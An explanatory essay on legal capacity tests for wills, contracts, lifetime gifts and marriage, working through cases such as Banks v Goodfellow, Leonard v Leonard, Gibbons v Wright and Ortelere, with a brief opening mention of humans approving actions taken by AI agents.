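# Legal capacity thresholds for wills, contracts, gifts and marriage, and what they suggest for approving AI actions

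## What legal capacity is and how courts test it

Capacity is the mental ability a person must have for an act such as making a will or signing a contract to be legally valid. Dementia, a brain injury or a severe mental illness can take it away, permanently or temporarily. Courts in England, the United States, Australia and Canada ask whether the person could understand the act in dispute, not whether they are competent in general. The threshold (how much the person must be able to understand) is higher for some acts than for others. A similar problem now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending messages or spending money, because a human who approves such an action may understand a great deal about it or almost nothing.

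### Four acts and when they take effect

Edith, an invented example, is an 81-year-old widow with early dementia. She has a son and a daughter, and owns a house worth £300,000 and £15,000 in savings. In one spring she signs a will, hires a roofer for £4,000, gives the house to her daughter and marries a friend called Tom.

Edith's will settles who receives her property when she dies. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, explains in *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) that a will takes effect only when the testator (the person who makes it) dies. The testator can revoke it at any time before then, so Edith loses nothing on the day she signs. Her agreement with the roofer is a contract, an exchange of promises that a court will enforce. It binds both sides once they agree, and if Edith changes her mind she will usually owe the roofer something.

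The transfer of the house is a lifetime gift because Edith gets nothing in return and it takes effect while she is alive. Once it is complete, she cannot take the house back just because she regrets it. Marriage changes a couple's legal status from the ceremony until one of them dies or a court ends the marriage. In England and Wales, a wedding also normally revokes any will either spouse has already made, so Edith's marriage would cancel the will she signed a few weeks earlier. Respondents to the Law Commission's consultation said that most people do not know about this rule.

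### One act, at one time

In the UK Supreme Court's *Dunhill v Burgin* (2014), Lady Hale restated that English judges generally assess a person's capacity for the decision or activity in question, not their capacity overall. Section 2 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, the main statute on capacity in England and Wales, likewise defines incapacity "in relation to a matter" and "at the material time". Under the same section, age, appearance or a medical condition cannot establish incapacity alone. Edith's diagnosis is therefore evidence about her capacity for each of her four acts, but it cannot by itself show that she lacked capacity for any of them.

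A finding that she cannot manage her own affairs would not settle them either. 39 Essex Chambers' *A, B & C v X, Y & Z* (2012), a case summary by barristers, describes an elderly man with dementia whose capacity Hedley J had to assess for several acts. The judge found him unable to manage his affairs but declined to declare that he lacked capacity to marry or to make a will. He reasoned that managing one's affairs is a continuous task with unpredictable and sometimes urgent demands, while making a will is a single act, and there would be many times when the man could still do it.

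Courts also assess capacity as of a particular date. A 2021 judgment on the National Archives website concerned a woman who had regained capacity in almost every respect after an accident. The court still had to decide whether she had lacked capacity to consent to marriage on 1 June 2013.

How widely a judge defines the act can decide a capacity case. Ms Dunhill suffered a severe head injury when a motorcycle struck her, and on the day of her trial she settled her claim for £12,500. Properly pleaded, the claim would have been worth at least £790,000, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Dunhill v Burgin (Nos 1 & 2)* (2014). The first judge asked whether she could understand the settlement and found that she could. The Supreme Court asked whether she could conduct the claim she actually had, and both sides accepted that she could not. Lady Hale pointed out that under the narrower test, a person's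 capacity would depend on whether her lawyers gave her good advice, bad advice or none. That test was easier to pass, but passing it did not protect Ms Dunhill from a choice that other people had framed badly.

### The presumption of capacity and the four abilities

Under section 1 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, everyone is presumed to have capacity until someone establishes otherwise. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed, or merely because their decision is unwise. Edith's children may think it foolish of her to marry Tom after three months, but that is no ground for finding that she lacks capacity. The judge MacDonald J, in a summary of the law that appears in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *A capacity masterclass from MacDonald J*, goes further and treats the outcome of the decision as irrelevant.

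Section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 breaks decision-making into four abilities, which apply to the gift of the house as follows.

- **Understand.** Edith must be able to understand the relevant information, which includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of giving the house away, of keeping it and of deciding nothing. One such consequence is that she could no longer sell it to pay for a care home. An explanation in simple language or with pictures is enough if she can follow it.
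- **Retain.** She must be able to hold the information in mind, but a short period will do. Forgetting the conversation the next day does not by itself defeat capacity.
- **Use or weigh.** She must be able to bring the information to bear on the choice. Someone who can recite the facts and cannot reason with them fails here.
- **Communicate.** She must be able to convey her decision, by speech, sign language or any other means.

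A person who lacks any one of the four abilities lacks capacity, provided that the cause is an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain. If fear of her daughter is the only reason Edith cannot weigh the gift, she does not lack capacity under this test.

The Act left in place the older tests that judges had developed for wills, gifts, contracts and marriage. Its definition of capacity applies "for the purposes of this Act", which chiefly means decisions about living people in the Court of Protection, the specialist court for adults who may lack capacity. The official code of practice allows judges in other courts to adopt the definition if they think it appropriate. In *Kicks & Anor v Leigh* (2014), a High Court judge applied the older test to a lifetime gift and remarked that the statutory test would have led to the same result. Judges have disagreed over which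 test governs wills. The older tests share a principle, which English courts took from the Australian case *Gibbons v Wright* (1954), that the understanding required depends on the particular transaction.

### Being able to understand and actually understanding

In *Kicks v Leigh*, Joyce Smith, then in her eighties, sold her home in April 2010, and the solicitors paid the proceeds of £292,899.92 into the joint account of her daughter and son-in-law. The daughter called it a gift. After Mrs Smith died, two of her grandchildren, who stood to inherit under her will, sued to recover the money.

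There was no evidence that anyone had explained the gift to Mrs Smith, or that she grasped what it would do to her will or her means of paying for care. The judge held that this did not show incapacity, because the test was whether she would have been capable of understanding the gift if someone had fully explained its nature and effect. The evidence on this was mixed. She had scored 23 on a common dementia screening test, which her doctor read as very mild impairment, and had done poorly on a short-term memory test. A solicitor who met her five months before the gift to discuss a power of attorney (a document authorising someone else to act for her) had no concerns. The grandchildren called no expert medical witness, and their case on capacity failed.

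So a court testing capacity asks whether the person could have understood the transaction if it had been explained to them, even if nobody explained it. If nobody tells Edith that the gift will leave her with only £15,000, she may have capacity even though she does not understand what she is doing. This is fair to her, because she does not lose legal powers when other people explain things badly. It also means that a finding of capacity is no evidence that she knew what she was signing. For wills, a separate rule covers part of that gap. The Law Commission describes a requirement of "knowledge and approval", under which the testator must in fact have understood the contents and effects of the will and intended to make it in those terms.

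### Proving capacity before the act and after death

A solicitor or doctor can assess Edith before she signs anything. For wills, judges have developed a rule of good practice, the Golden Rule, on who should assess a testator's capacity and when. The Court of Protection can also rule on a living person's capacity and, if the person lacks the capacity to make a will, make one for them.

Many disputes begin only after the best witness, the person whose capacity is in question, has died. Nobody can prove a will valid until the testator dies, which may be years after signing it. The High Court's *Helen Ginger & Ors v Robert Mickleburgh & Ors* (2026) concerned a will that Michael Gwilliam signed in December 2014, more than seven years before his death and eleven before the judgment. In such cases judges rely on the remaining evidence, which in *Kicks* included medical records, the recollections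 of relatives and professionals, and the circumstances of the transaction.

The person who alleges incapacity must prove it on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). Under the judge-made rules, if evidence raises a real doubt about capacity, the side defending the act must then produce evidence of capacity. It is less clear whether the burden shifts this way under the 2005 Act, and the judge in *Kicks* thought it arguable that it never does. For wills, the starting point depends partly on the document. If Edith's will meets the formal requirements and appears rational, her son must produce evidence to cast doubt on her capacity. If the will appears irrational, that is easier for him to do. The content of a decision can therefore affect who has to prove what, even though a foolish choice does not prove incapacity.

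### Void and voidable acts

A void act never had legal effect, while a voidable act stands until someone with the right to challenge it has it set aside. If Edith lacked capacity to make her will, the will is void, and her property passes under an earlier valid will or under the intestacy rules, which determine who inherits when there is no valid will.

Contracts need a different rule because the other party may have relied on them in good faith. In *Dunhill*, the UK Supreme Court stated that a contract by a person without capacity is valid unless the other side knew of the incapacity or ought to have known. A roofer who had no reason to suspect that Edith lacked capacity can hold her to the £4,000. Settlements of lawsuits are an exception, since court rules require a judge to approve any settlement by a person who lacks the capacity to litigate. Ms Dunhill's settlement therefore failed whether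 or not the motorcyclist could have known of her condition. Even when a contract fails, section 7 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires the person who lacked capacity to pay a reasonable price for necessary goods and services.

Under the Matrimonial Causes Act 1973, a marriage is voidable if either party did not validly consent because of unsoundness of mind. Proceedings must normally begin within three years of the wedding, and an annulled marriage still counts as having existed until the order becomes final. In 2023 the Court of Appeal held in *Re SA* that a voidable marriage therefore starts out fully valid. *Voidable marriages* (Mostyn, 2024), by a former High Court judge, disputes that reading. The point affects property, because the wedding would revoke Edith's will even if she lacked the capacity to marry Tom.

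Whether a gift is void or voidable can determine who bears the loss once the recipient has passed the property on. Lawyers raised the issue in a High Court case about a 1998 deed to a house that later passed to a buyer. A buyer who knew nothing of the original owner's incapacity could keep the house if the deed was merely voidable, but not if it was void, because the seller would never have owned the house.

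### Undue influence

Mrs Smith's grandchildren lost on capacity but recovered the money on the ground of undue influence. Undue influence is pressure or abuse of trust that makes an act not truly the person's own, even if they had capacity. Someone challenging a lifetime gift can raise a presumption of undue influence by showing a relationship of trust or dominance and a transaction that calls for an explanation. The recipient must then show that the giver acted freely and after informed thought, often by proving that the giver had independent advice.

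The High Court found that Mrs Smith was frightened of upsetting her only surviving daughter, who had moved her away from home against her wishes and told care-home staff to keep other relatives out. The gift disposed of Mrs Smith's main asset, and she had received no independent advice about it. The lack of an explanation had not affected the finding on capacity, but it weighed heavily against the daughter when the court decided whether the gift should stand. She had to repay the full sum with interest.

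Wills are harder to challenge on this ground because the challenger must prove coercion and cannot rely on a presumption. The Law Commission describes coercion as pressure that overpowered the testator's mind without convincing them. *Led but not driven*, a Trusts and Estates case note on a 2026 High Court decision, stresses that courts must keep the two sets of rules distinct. If Edith's daughter had pressed her for both the house and the will, a court could set aside the gift on the presumption alone and leave the will in force.

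## Making a will: Banks v Goodfellow (1870)

When relatives dispute a will after the testator's death, English judges still use a test from 1870 to decide whether the testator had testamentary capacity (the capacity to make a will). Chief Justice Sir Alexander Cockburn set out the test in *Banks v Goodfellow*, a Queen's Bench case about a man who believed that devils were pursuing him. The Law Commission has proposed replacing this test with the one in the Mental Capacity Act 2005.

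### John Banks and his niece

John Banks was a patient in the county lunatic asylum in 1841. After his discharge he believed that a man called Featherstone Alexander was pursuing and molesting him. He still believed this after Alexander died, and any mention of the name made him violently excited. He also thought he could see evil spirits pursuing him. From September 1863 he had a series of epileptic fits, and the doctor who treated him considered him insane and unable to do business throughout that period.

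Other witnesses described a man who was careful with his money. On 2 December 1863 his rent collector, Tolson, brought an attorney to see him at Banks's request. Banks produced an 1838 will that benefited a sister who had since died, and asked for a similar one leaving his property to his niece, Margaret Goodfellow, who lived with him. At the same meeting he added up the rents on his cottages, offered Tolson a seven-year lease at £76 a year and turned down a cheque because there was no bank nearby. On 27 December he read the finished will two or three times and signed it.

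Banks died in 1865, and Margaret died two years later, unmarried and under age. As his heir, she would have inherited even without a will. But under the inheritance rules of the time, property she took by will passed on her death to her own heir, who was not a blood relation of Banks. Without the will, it would have gone back to Banks's family, so the person who was by then his heir sued to have the will declared invalid.

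The jury upheld the will. The heir asked for a new trial, arguing that the judge should have told the jury that a delusion was enough to destroy Banks's capacity, even if it was dormant when he signed.

### Why the court rejected the earlier rule

Two earlier decisions supported the heir. The Privy Council in *Waring v Waring* (1848) and the Court of Probate in *Smith v Tebbitt* (1867) had treated the mind as one and indivisible. On that view, any delusion makes the whole mind unsound, so the person cannot make a will, even if the delusion has little or nothing to do with their property.

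The Queen's Bench declined to follow the two earlier decisions. Neither had depended on the doctrine, because both testators had wide-ranging delusions that had plainly affected their wills. Cockburn also thought the doctrine did not fit what doctors knew of mental illness, in which one faculty could fail while the rest kept working.

Cockburn's main argument started from the purpose of a will. English law lets people choose who inherits their property, instead of distributing it by a fixed rule, on the assumption that most of them will judge their relatives' needs and merits better than a rule could. The only good reason to deny someone that choice is that they cannot take those considerations into account. A delusion that leaves this ability intact, and could not have influenced the gifts in the will, is therefore no reason to deny them the choice. Courts already upheld the wills of old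 people with failing minds if they could still understand what they were doing, and Cockburn saw no reason to apply a different standard to mental illness.

Banks's delusions had no connection with his niece or his cottages, so the will stood. But Cockburn said that once there is evidence of a delusion, a court should begin by distrusting the will, especially if the testator has passed over close relatives.

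### The four elements of the test

Cockburn's test has four elements. The testator must understand the nature of making a will and its effects, understand the extent of their property, and be able to appreciate the claims of people they ought to consider. A disorder of the mind must also not lead them to make gifts they would not otherwise have made. Cockburn wrote "shall understand", but modern courts require only the ability to understand, as Brook (2021) explains in *The Role of Knowledge and Approval in Retrospective Assessments of Capacity*.

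In *Leonard v Leonard* (2024), the High Court applied all four elements to the will of Jack Leonard, an engineer and businessman who died in 2019 leaving about £5.4 million. He signed the will in October 2015, when he was 83 and had dementia. It was more generous to his second wife's family than his previous will, made in 2007. His four children challenged it. By their rough, undisputed calculation, it cut their average share from £615,000 to £459,000.

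**The nature of the act and its effects.** Dr Leonard knew that he was making a will and that it would dispose of his property after his death. His wife's family argued that this was enough, but the judge held that he also had to be able to understand what this particular will would do, and that he could not. A testator can have capacity without foreseeing every possible consequence. *Statutory Wills* (Curtice, Harding and Milward, 2017) describes the case of Mrs Walker, who signed her will about six weeks before she died of a brain tumour. The judge doubted whether she fully understood its ramifications but upheld it. The paper concludes that the threshold for wills is lower than the one in the 2005 Act, which also covers a decision's consequences.

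**The extent of the property.** A testator needs only a general idea of what they own. Dr Leonard met this requirement even though he had given his adviser wrong values and left out some assets. The judge was satisfied that he would have recognised his houses and investments if reminded of them. Edith, the widow in the earlier example, would not meet it if she thought she was leaving only her £15,000 of savings and could not understand that she owned a house, even with the deeds in front of her.

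**The claims of others.** Here too Dr Leonard passed, although he had become confused about who was who in his wife's family. A testator who forgets names does not necessarily fail. In *Couwenbergh v Valkova* (2008), a testator failed because she could not remember who her close friends or relatives were, or could not recognise them. The testator has to be able to think about the people who will get nothing as well as those who will benefit. Cockburn relied on *Harwood v Baker* (1840), in which a dying man had left everything to his second wife. The Privy Council asked whether he was capable of recalling his other relatives, understanding their claims and deciding to exclude them, rather than whether he knew that his wife would get everything. A testator who can do this is free to leave them nothing.

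**No disorder that shapes the gifts.** Banks passed because his delusions had no bearing on his will. Cockburn's example of someone who would fail was a man who believes that people are persecuting him and leaves out a child he should have provided for. A court could infer that the delusion had influenced the will even if the man had never named the child among his enemies. The disorder need not involve delusions. In *Sharp v Adam* (2006), the Court of Appeal upheld a finding that a man with multiple sclerosis met the other three requirements but failed this one, because his will was irrational.

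Dr Leonard also failed on this ground, because of how the will treated his son Andrew. Andrew had long-term medical problems and lived in a house in Virginia that his father owned and wanted him to inherit. The new will relied on a separate American will to give Andrew the house, but Dr Leonard never made one. That left Andrew with an option under the 2007 will to buy the house, and the new will tied up the money he would have needed until his stepmother died. The judge found that Dr Leonard would not have left his son's future so uncertain if he had been well.

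This element requires a judge to look at the result of the will, which is awkward because the law allows people to make unfair wills. The judge in *Leonard* applied it with restraint, holding that the larger share for Dr Leonard's wife's family was neither irrational nor out of character, since he had grown very fond of them. Her finding about his son Andrew is harder to separate from her finding on the effects of the will, because she also said that Dr Leonard still recognised Andrew's claim but could not understand the clauses meant to satisfy it.

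### How the threshold varies from one will to another

Because the test applies to the particular will, some wills require much more understanding than others. In 2013 Jeanne MacDougall, who had dementia, signed a codicil (an amendment to a will) whose only effect, according to the High Court's *Gary Alexander MacDougall v Lloyd Philip Thomas & Ors* (2026), was to replace one executor with another. A person making that change needs to understand little beyond who will administer the estate. Banks's will was simple too, since it left everything to one person.

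Dr Leonard's will dealt with two English houses on different terms. It put most of his remaining estate into a trust for his wife during her lifetime, with a power to pay capital to her. After her death, four-sevenths would go to his children and three-sevenths to her family, with adjustments for what three of his children had already received. The will also left parts of the 2007 will in force for his American and French property.

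Tests in August 2015 had put his general intellectual ability in the average to superior range, but he did worse than expected on executive function, which includes planning and weighing options. He could still pay bills, book a holiday and write to his insurers about his helicopter. The judge gave this little weight because those tasks were much simpler than understanding the will. She accepted that he grasped the "big picture", that his wife would keep her home for life and the estate would then be split seven ways. But he could not understand why this required a trust, how the trust would work, or that payments of capital to his wife might use up the estate before anyone else received a share.

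McDonnell and Vare, in *Key Takeaways from Leonard v Leonard*, welcome the ruling that a testator must be able to understand the particular will, and note that there had been little authority on the point. They were the children's barristers, so their approval is unsurprising. The ruling leaves some doubt about which of a will's effects the testator must be able to understand. In *Simon v Byford* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that a testator need understand only the immediate consequences of a will, not the collateral ones. Yet the judge in *Leonard* relied partly on Dr Leonard's inability to understand the potential for disputes between the two families, which looks like a collateral consequence. This did not affect the result, because he did not understand the trust either, but it could matter in a closer case.

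The ruling also means that the person who drafts a will partly determines how much capacity the testator needs. Dr Leonard had repeatedly asked for a simple will leaving everything to his wife, whom he trusted to pass it on. He might have had capacity to sign that will on the same day, but the judge did not have to decide this.

### Parker v Felgate: instructions first, signature later

People often fall ill between giving a solicitor instructions for a will and signing it. A lawyer's blog post, *Parker v. Felgate* (2017), recounts the facts of the leading case, from 1883. Georgina Compton, who had kidney disease, told her solicitor that she wanted to leave £500 to her father, £250 to her brother and the rest to the children's hospital in Great Ormond Street. Her condition worsened while he was on holiday, and his partner drew up the will from his notes. By 29 August 1882 she was drifting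 in and out of consciousness. A doctor rustled the will in front of her face to rouse her, told her what it was and asked whether she wanted a woman who was present to sign it for her. She said yes, and died four days later.

The jury found that she did not remember her instructions when the will was signed for her and could not have understood each clause. But it also found that she knew she was making the will for which she had given those instructions. The judge, Sir James Hannen, had told the jury that this knowledge was enough, so the will was valid.

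As the courts now state the rule, a person who lacks testamentary capacity when signing can still make a valid will if:

- they had capacity when they gave a solicitor their instructions;
- the will carries out those instructions and still reflects what they want; and
- when they sign, they can understand, and do understand, that they are signing a will for which they gave instructions.

The gap between giving instructions and signing a will can be long. *Making amends* (Fudakowska, Cloherty and Hewitt, 2010) describes a man who gave instructions in April 2000 and signed in September 2001, after he had lost full capacity. The Court of Appeal applied the rule in his case, *Perrins v Holland* (2010).

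The rule requires less of the person at the moment of signing because they have already made the real decision. Unlike the *Banks* test, it requires actual understanding, though only of one simple fact. Its weak point is the draft, because a testator in Ms Compton's condition could not have noticed a mistake in it and depended on the solicitor to have followed her instructions. Dr Leonard's wife's family relied on the rule as a fallback, but none of its conditions was met: he had lacked capacity for such a complex will when he sent his last instructions in July 2015, the will did not carry them out, and there was no evidence that he knew what he was signing.

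Without earlier instructions to rely on, a simple "yes" proves much less. Brook discusses *Franks v Sinclair* (2006), in which a frail woman had capacity and heard her whole will read aloud. The judge held that this did not prove that she knew and approved its contents, because a key clause was in technical language that most people could not follow. In *Kassim v Saeed* (2019), another judge suggested that a drafter whose client struggles with English should ask the client to paraphrase the will before signing it.

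In *Singellos v Singellos* (2010), Andrew Simmonds QC, sitting as a deputy High Court judge, extended the rule to lifetime gifts. The New Law Journal's *Will* (2010) reports that no court had done so before, but that he did not see this as an obstacle. Dunn's *Lifetime Gifts* calls this an important extension. Applying the rule to gifts is riskier for the person signing than applying it to wills, because a giver who relies on old instructions loses the property at once and may no longer be able to tell whether they can spare it.

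### Medical assessment before signing

The Golden Rule is meant to prevent disputes of this kind. A solicitor who prepares a will for someone who is old or has been seriously ill should arrange for a doctor to check the person's capacity and understanding and record the findings at the time. The rule is useful for the evidence it produces, but following it does not guarantee that a court will uphold the will, and breaking it does not make the will invalid.

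Nobody followed it for Dr Leonard. A chartered tax adviser at a law firm drafted his 2015 will, and she had not met him for almost a year when he signed it at home. She told the court that she was "totally satisfied" that he had capacity. The judge called her view worthless because she had missed obvious warning signs, including his struggle to understand an earlier draft. The judge also found that the adviser's mistakes had almost certainly made it harder for him to understand what he was doing. The court refused to uphold the 2015 will, so his 2007 will took effect.

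No one had assessed Dr Leonard's capacity when he made his will, so the court had to reconstruct his state of mind eight years later. It heard 25 witnesses and two medical experts, who had never examined him and disagreed about his capacity. It helped his children that specialists had tested him for other reasons a few months before he signed. In *MacDougall*, too, no doctor had assessed the testator's capacity to make a will, and the adviser who drafted her disputed 2011 will kept no notes of their meetings. By the trial in 2026, the professionals involved remembered almost nothing.

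After *Leonard*, a doctor also has to ask whether the patient understands the particular will, not just what a will is. Dr Leonard knew what a will is, and would have passed an assessment that asked only that without understanding the document he was about to sign.

### The American formulation

The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which American courts often follow. Under section 8.1 of its *Restatement (Third) of Property* (2003), a person making a will must be able to understand, in a general way, what property they have, who the "natural objects" of their bounty are (usually close family) and what the will does with the property. They must also be able to relate these things to one another and form an orderly desire about who should get what. California's statute on wills has a similar list.

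Most of this matches *Banks*, but the Restatement explicitly requires the ability to relate these elements to one another, which English judges have had to read into Cockburn's words. It leaves delusions to its commentary, under which a gift fails only to the extent that a delusion produced it. It applies the same standard to revocable gifts, grouping wills with other transfers that a person can still undo.

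The resemblance arises because Cockburn drew on American cases. One of them, *Harrison v Rowan*, from the early nineteenth century, contains a similar list. The judge added that a person might be able to make a will but unable to handle a contract to buy or sell property. He reasoned that most people have thought for years about who should inherit from them, while a business deal is at least partly new. That was true of Banks, who wanted his niece to have what he had once left to his sister, but much less true of Dr Leonard, whose trust was as unfamiliar to him as any commercial contract.

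## Making a contract: Gibbons v Wright (1954) and Ortelere (1969)

Unlike a will, a contract has a second party who may already have relied on it. English law therefore lets a contract stand if the other party had no reason to suspect incapacity, as *Dunhill v Burgin* confirmed. Many American courts give that party less protection, and some will undo a contract even if the person whose capacity is in question fully understood it.

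### Two sisters and a £10 mortgage

Olinda and Ethel Rose Gibbons owned land in Hobart, Tasmania, with their brother Gustav. They were joint tenants, so when one owner died, the others would take that owner's share, and the last survivor would own everything. Gustav died in April 1943. The sisters agreed to put his widow, Bessie, in his place, and in July 1944 the three women became joint tenants.

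Within months the sisters began to undo this. In October 1944 each mortgaged her interest in part of the land to a solicitor, Reginald Wright, for a loan of £10. In December 1945 each transferred her third of the rest to the other. If valid, these transactions ended the joint tenancy, so each sister's third would pass to her own estate. Both sisters died in 1946. Bessie then owned a third of the land if the transactions were valid, and all of it if they were void.

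Bessie sued Wright, who was both the sisters' lender and the executor of their wills. A jury found that neither sister had been capable of understanding the mortgages or the swap.

The High Court of Australia decided the appeal in *Gibbons v Wright* (1954), which judges in several countries still cite. The court held that the law has no "fixed standard of sanity" for all transactions. Each party must be able to understand the general nature of what they are doing in the particular transaction, if someone explains it. The judges relied on *Ball v Mannin* (1829), in which the House of Lords rejected the argument that only "idiocy", a total absence of reason, could invalidate a deed. The Lords also doubted the trial judge's direction that the signer must be incapable of the ordinary affairs of life for the deed to be invalid.

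### When the general nature of a document includes its effect

A person signing a contract usually has to be able to understand what the document broadly does, which the court in Gibbons v Wright called its "general purport", but not every clause. If the document is only a means of carrying out a wider transaction, the person may also have to be able to understand that transaction.

The sisters' documents were of this kind. A sister who understood only that she was borrowing £10 against her land, or exchanging one third for an identical third, would have missed the document's purpose. The court therefore held that the sisters had to be able to understand that the last survivor would no longer take everything, and that each sister's third would go to her estate if she still held it when she died.

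The court did not require the sisters to understand why a £10 mortgage has this effect, which is a technical point of property law. The English judge in *Leonard v Leonard* required more, counting it against Dr Leonard that he could not understand how the trust in his will would work. The difference may lie in the documents, since the sisters' new position, unlike Dr Leonard's, was easy to explain without the legal details.

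### Why Bessie Gibbons still lost

The High Court accepted that the sisters had lacked capacity but still dismissed Bessie's appeal. It held that the mortgages and the swap were at most voidable, and that only the sisters or their representatives could set them aside. Neither sister had tried to, and Wright, who now represented them, maintained that the documents were valid. Bessie was an outsider to the transactions, so she could not cancel them.

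Her lawyer had argued that a person who cannot understand a deed cannot consent to it, so no deed exists. The judges rejected this because, unlike a sleepwalker who writes their name on a contract, someone who means to sign has signed, even if they cannot understand what the document does. Their incapacity gives them grounds to object if the other party knew about it and tries to enforce the contract.

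This reasoning goes back to a doctrine, developed by English courts from the reign of Edward III, that no adult could plead their own insanity. Judges later made an exception for contracts in which the other party had known of the insanity. They eventually abandoned the doctrine but still required the other party to have known.

### What the other party knew

The leading English case, *Imperial Loan Co v Stone* (1892), concerned a man who had signed a promissory note as surety, making himself liable for a debt if the borrower did not pay. A jury found that he was insane when he signed but did not decide whether the lender knew. Lord Esher, in the Court of Appeal, said the contract bound the man as if he had been sane, unless he could also prove that the lender knew he was incapable of understanding it. Courts now also accept proof that the other party ought to have known.

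Solicitors tried to narrow the rule again in the Senior Courts Costs Office's *Furley Page LLP v KFL* (2025). Their client, a barrister aged 87, had hired them in October 2020, two months after doctors diagnosed him with dementia. They billed him £72,850.64, and his side argued that he had lacked capacity to hire them. The firm replied that he was bound by the contract unless it had actually known he lacked capacity. The judge rejected this argument, but the firm still won because, as the Association of Costs Lawyers' *Barrister with dementia had capacity to instruct law firm, costs judge rules* reports, the judge found that the barrister had capacity on the day he signed.

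The barrister's lawyer applied the principle in *Gibbons* to cost. He argued that even if the barrister had the capacity to agree to limited services at a modest price, he lacked the capacity to agree to an open-ended arrangement with mounting bills. Agreeing to an open-ended contract does require more capacity, because the person signing has to be able to imagine costs that nobody has yet estimated.

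The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, went furthest in protecting the other party in *Hart v O'Connor* (1985). Jack O'Connor, aged 83, agreed to sell farmland at a price to be set by an independent valuer. He was of unsound mind, but the buyer did not know this and had no reason to suspect it. McKendrick (2022) reproduces much of Lord Brightman's judgment in *Incapacity*, a contract law textbook chapter. Lord Brightman held that if a person appears sane, courts should judge their contract by the same standards as anyone else's. Like a sane person, they can escape the contract if the other party exploited them, but not merely because its terms are bad.

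### How a demanding test can protect very little

In reaching this view, the Privy Council disapproved of *Archer v Cutler* (1980), a New Zealand case about a woman with advanced dementia who agreed to sell land to her neighbour. She suggested $15,000, but he offered $17,000 because he thought it fairer. The judge found that she had been incapable of understanding the bargain, that the neighbour had not realised this, and that a properly informed seller would have expected at least $24,000. The judge refused to enforce the sale because it was unfair to her.

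After *Hart*, the low price alone would not release her from the contract. She would have failed the test of understanding at any threshold, and she would still have lost land worth at least $7,000 more than she was paid. A higher threshold would not have helped. The outcome would have depended on how she seemed to her neighbour, so the rule gives least protection to people who hide their impairment well.

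McKendrick thinks the rule leaves infirm people vulnerable and may tempt judges to stretch the evidence. The chapter's example is *Ayres v Hazelgrove* (1984), in which a man visited Lady Ayres, who had dementia, when she was alone at home and bought her paintings for a fraction of their value. He denied knowing about her condition, but the judge inferred that he must have known and set the sales aside. The visit made this easy to infer, but a judge could not have inferred the same about the neighbour who raised his own price.

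The legal scholar Peter Birks, whom McKendrick quotes, gives the best defence of the rule. Birks argued that if any old person's contract might later be set aside, nobody would deal with old people except under supervision, and they would lose their independence. Children are different because they do not need to be creditworthy, so an adult who contracts with a child gains nothing by proving ignorance of the child's age. Birks conceded, though, that a court could also undo a sale at an undervalue without much damage to old people's dignity. This concession is close to the rule in *Archer*.

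McKendrick replies that weak protection can also reduce old people's independence, because worried children will seek powers of attorney and take over their parents' finances. The chapter leans towards the rule in Scotland, where incapacity is enough to invalidate a contract whatever the other party knew. Neither side offers figures on how often people refuse to deal with the elderly or how often families take control. Scotland's rule does show, though, that a legal system can work without the knowledge requirement.

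### Grace Ortelere's pension

Grace Ortelere had taught elementary school in New York City since 1924. In March 1964 she had a breakdown and went on leave. Her psychiatrist diagnosed a psychosis marked by severe depression, and she also had hardening of the arteries in the brain. Her husband gave up his job as an electrician to look after her full time.

In 1958 she had chosen a pension option called Option One, which would pay her a reduced allowance and give her husband the balance of her reserve, the money set aside for her, if she died before using it up. On 11 February 1965, aged 60 and still under treatment, she switched to the maximum allowance, which would end at her death. The switch raised her pension from $375 to $450 a month. She died less than two months later, and her husband lost any claim to a reserve of $62,165. The switch could have brought her only about $150 by then. A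 dissenting judge in the court below, whose opinion appears in Cetient's *Ortelere v. Teachers' Retirement Board*, said that about half of the reserve had come from her own contributions.

Her husband sued to reverse the switch. He had taken her to the pension office that day, but did not know why she was going and was afraid to ask in case she became hysterical. His case was difficult because she had plainly understood her choice. Three days earlier she had sent the pension board eight precise questions about her options, including what she would receive if she named a beneficiary 27 years younger than herself. The trial judge found her mentally incompetent. An appeal court reversed that decision because New York's test depended mainly on understanding.

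In *Ortelere v. Teachers' Retirement Board* (1969), the New York Court of Appeals reversed the decision below by four votes to two and ordered a new trial. Judge Breitel, for the majority, accepted that Mrs. Ortelere fully understood the transaction. But he thought the traditional test dated from a time when psychiatry was primitive and people believed that mental illness affected all the faculties at once. He also thought it overlooked people who understand a transaction but, because of illness, cannot control what they do about it. Her psychiatrist had testified that she could not make any decision, and that patients with her illness could not decide whether to get out of bed.

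Breitel pointed out that criminal law had already begun to move beyond tests of understanding. He thought judges in civil cases had been reaching the results they wanted by finding unfairness or overreaching instead of admitting that the test was too narrow, and he preferred to change the test openly.

Breitel also limited the change by requiring a medically classified psychosis, since otherwise almost any contract could be challenged on psychological grounds. The other party must also have known of the illness or had notice of it. The board knew or should have known, because she was on medical leave and the school system's own doctors were involved. Breitel also considered the purpose of the public pension scheme, which was to protect its members and their families, and found that the scheme would suffer no substantial harm if the court undid one choice.

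Judge Jasen, dissenting, quoted her letter in full and argued that anyone who could write it could understand the answers. He also thought her choice was sensible, because the couple had no other income, the switch raised her pension by 20%, and nothing suggested that she would die soon. He thought a lay jury could apply the old test, while the new one would encourage frivolous claims and make contracts less secure.

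Jasen's criticism is strongest where the majority relies on the outcome. Breitel called the choice so "unwise and foolhardy" that a court might find that only psychosis explained it. It looks foolhardy mainly because she died so soon. If she had lived to 85, an extra $75 a month for two retired people might have looked prudent. But the letter shows only that she could ask good questions, which does not rebut the psychiatrist's evidence that she could not act on the answers.

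In England and Wales, the "use or weigh" part of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 could cover a difficulty like Mrs Ortelere's, and the fourth element of the *Banks* test does something similar for wills. The older English test for contracts focuses on understanding and has no obvious equivalent.

### The two-part American rule

Breitel drew on a draft of what became section 15 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, another of the American Law Institute's summaries of the law. Under this section a person can avoid a contract if, because of mental illness or defect:

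- they are unable to understand in a reasonable manner the nature and consequences of the transaction; or
- they cannot behave reasonably in the transaction, and the other party knows or should realise that they are ill or impaired.

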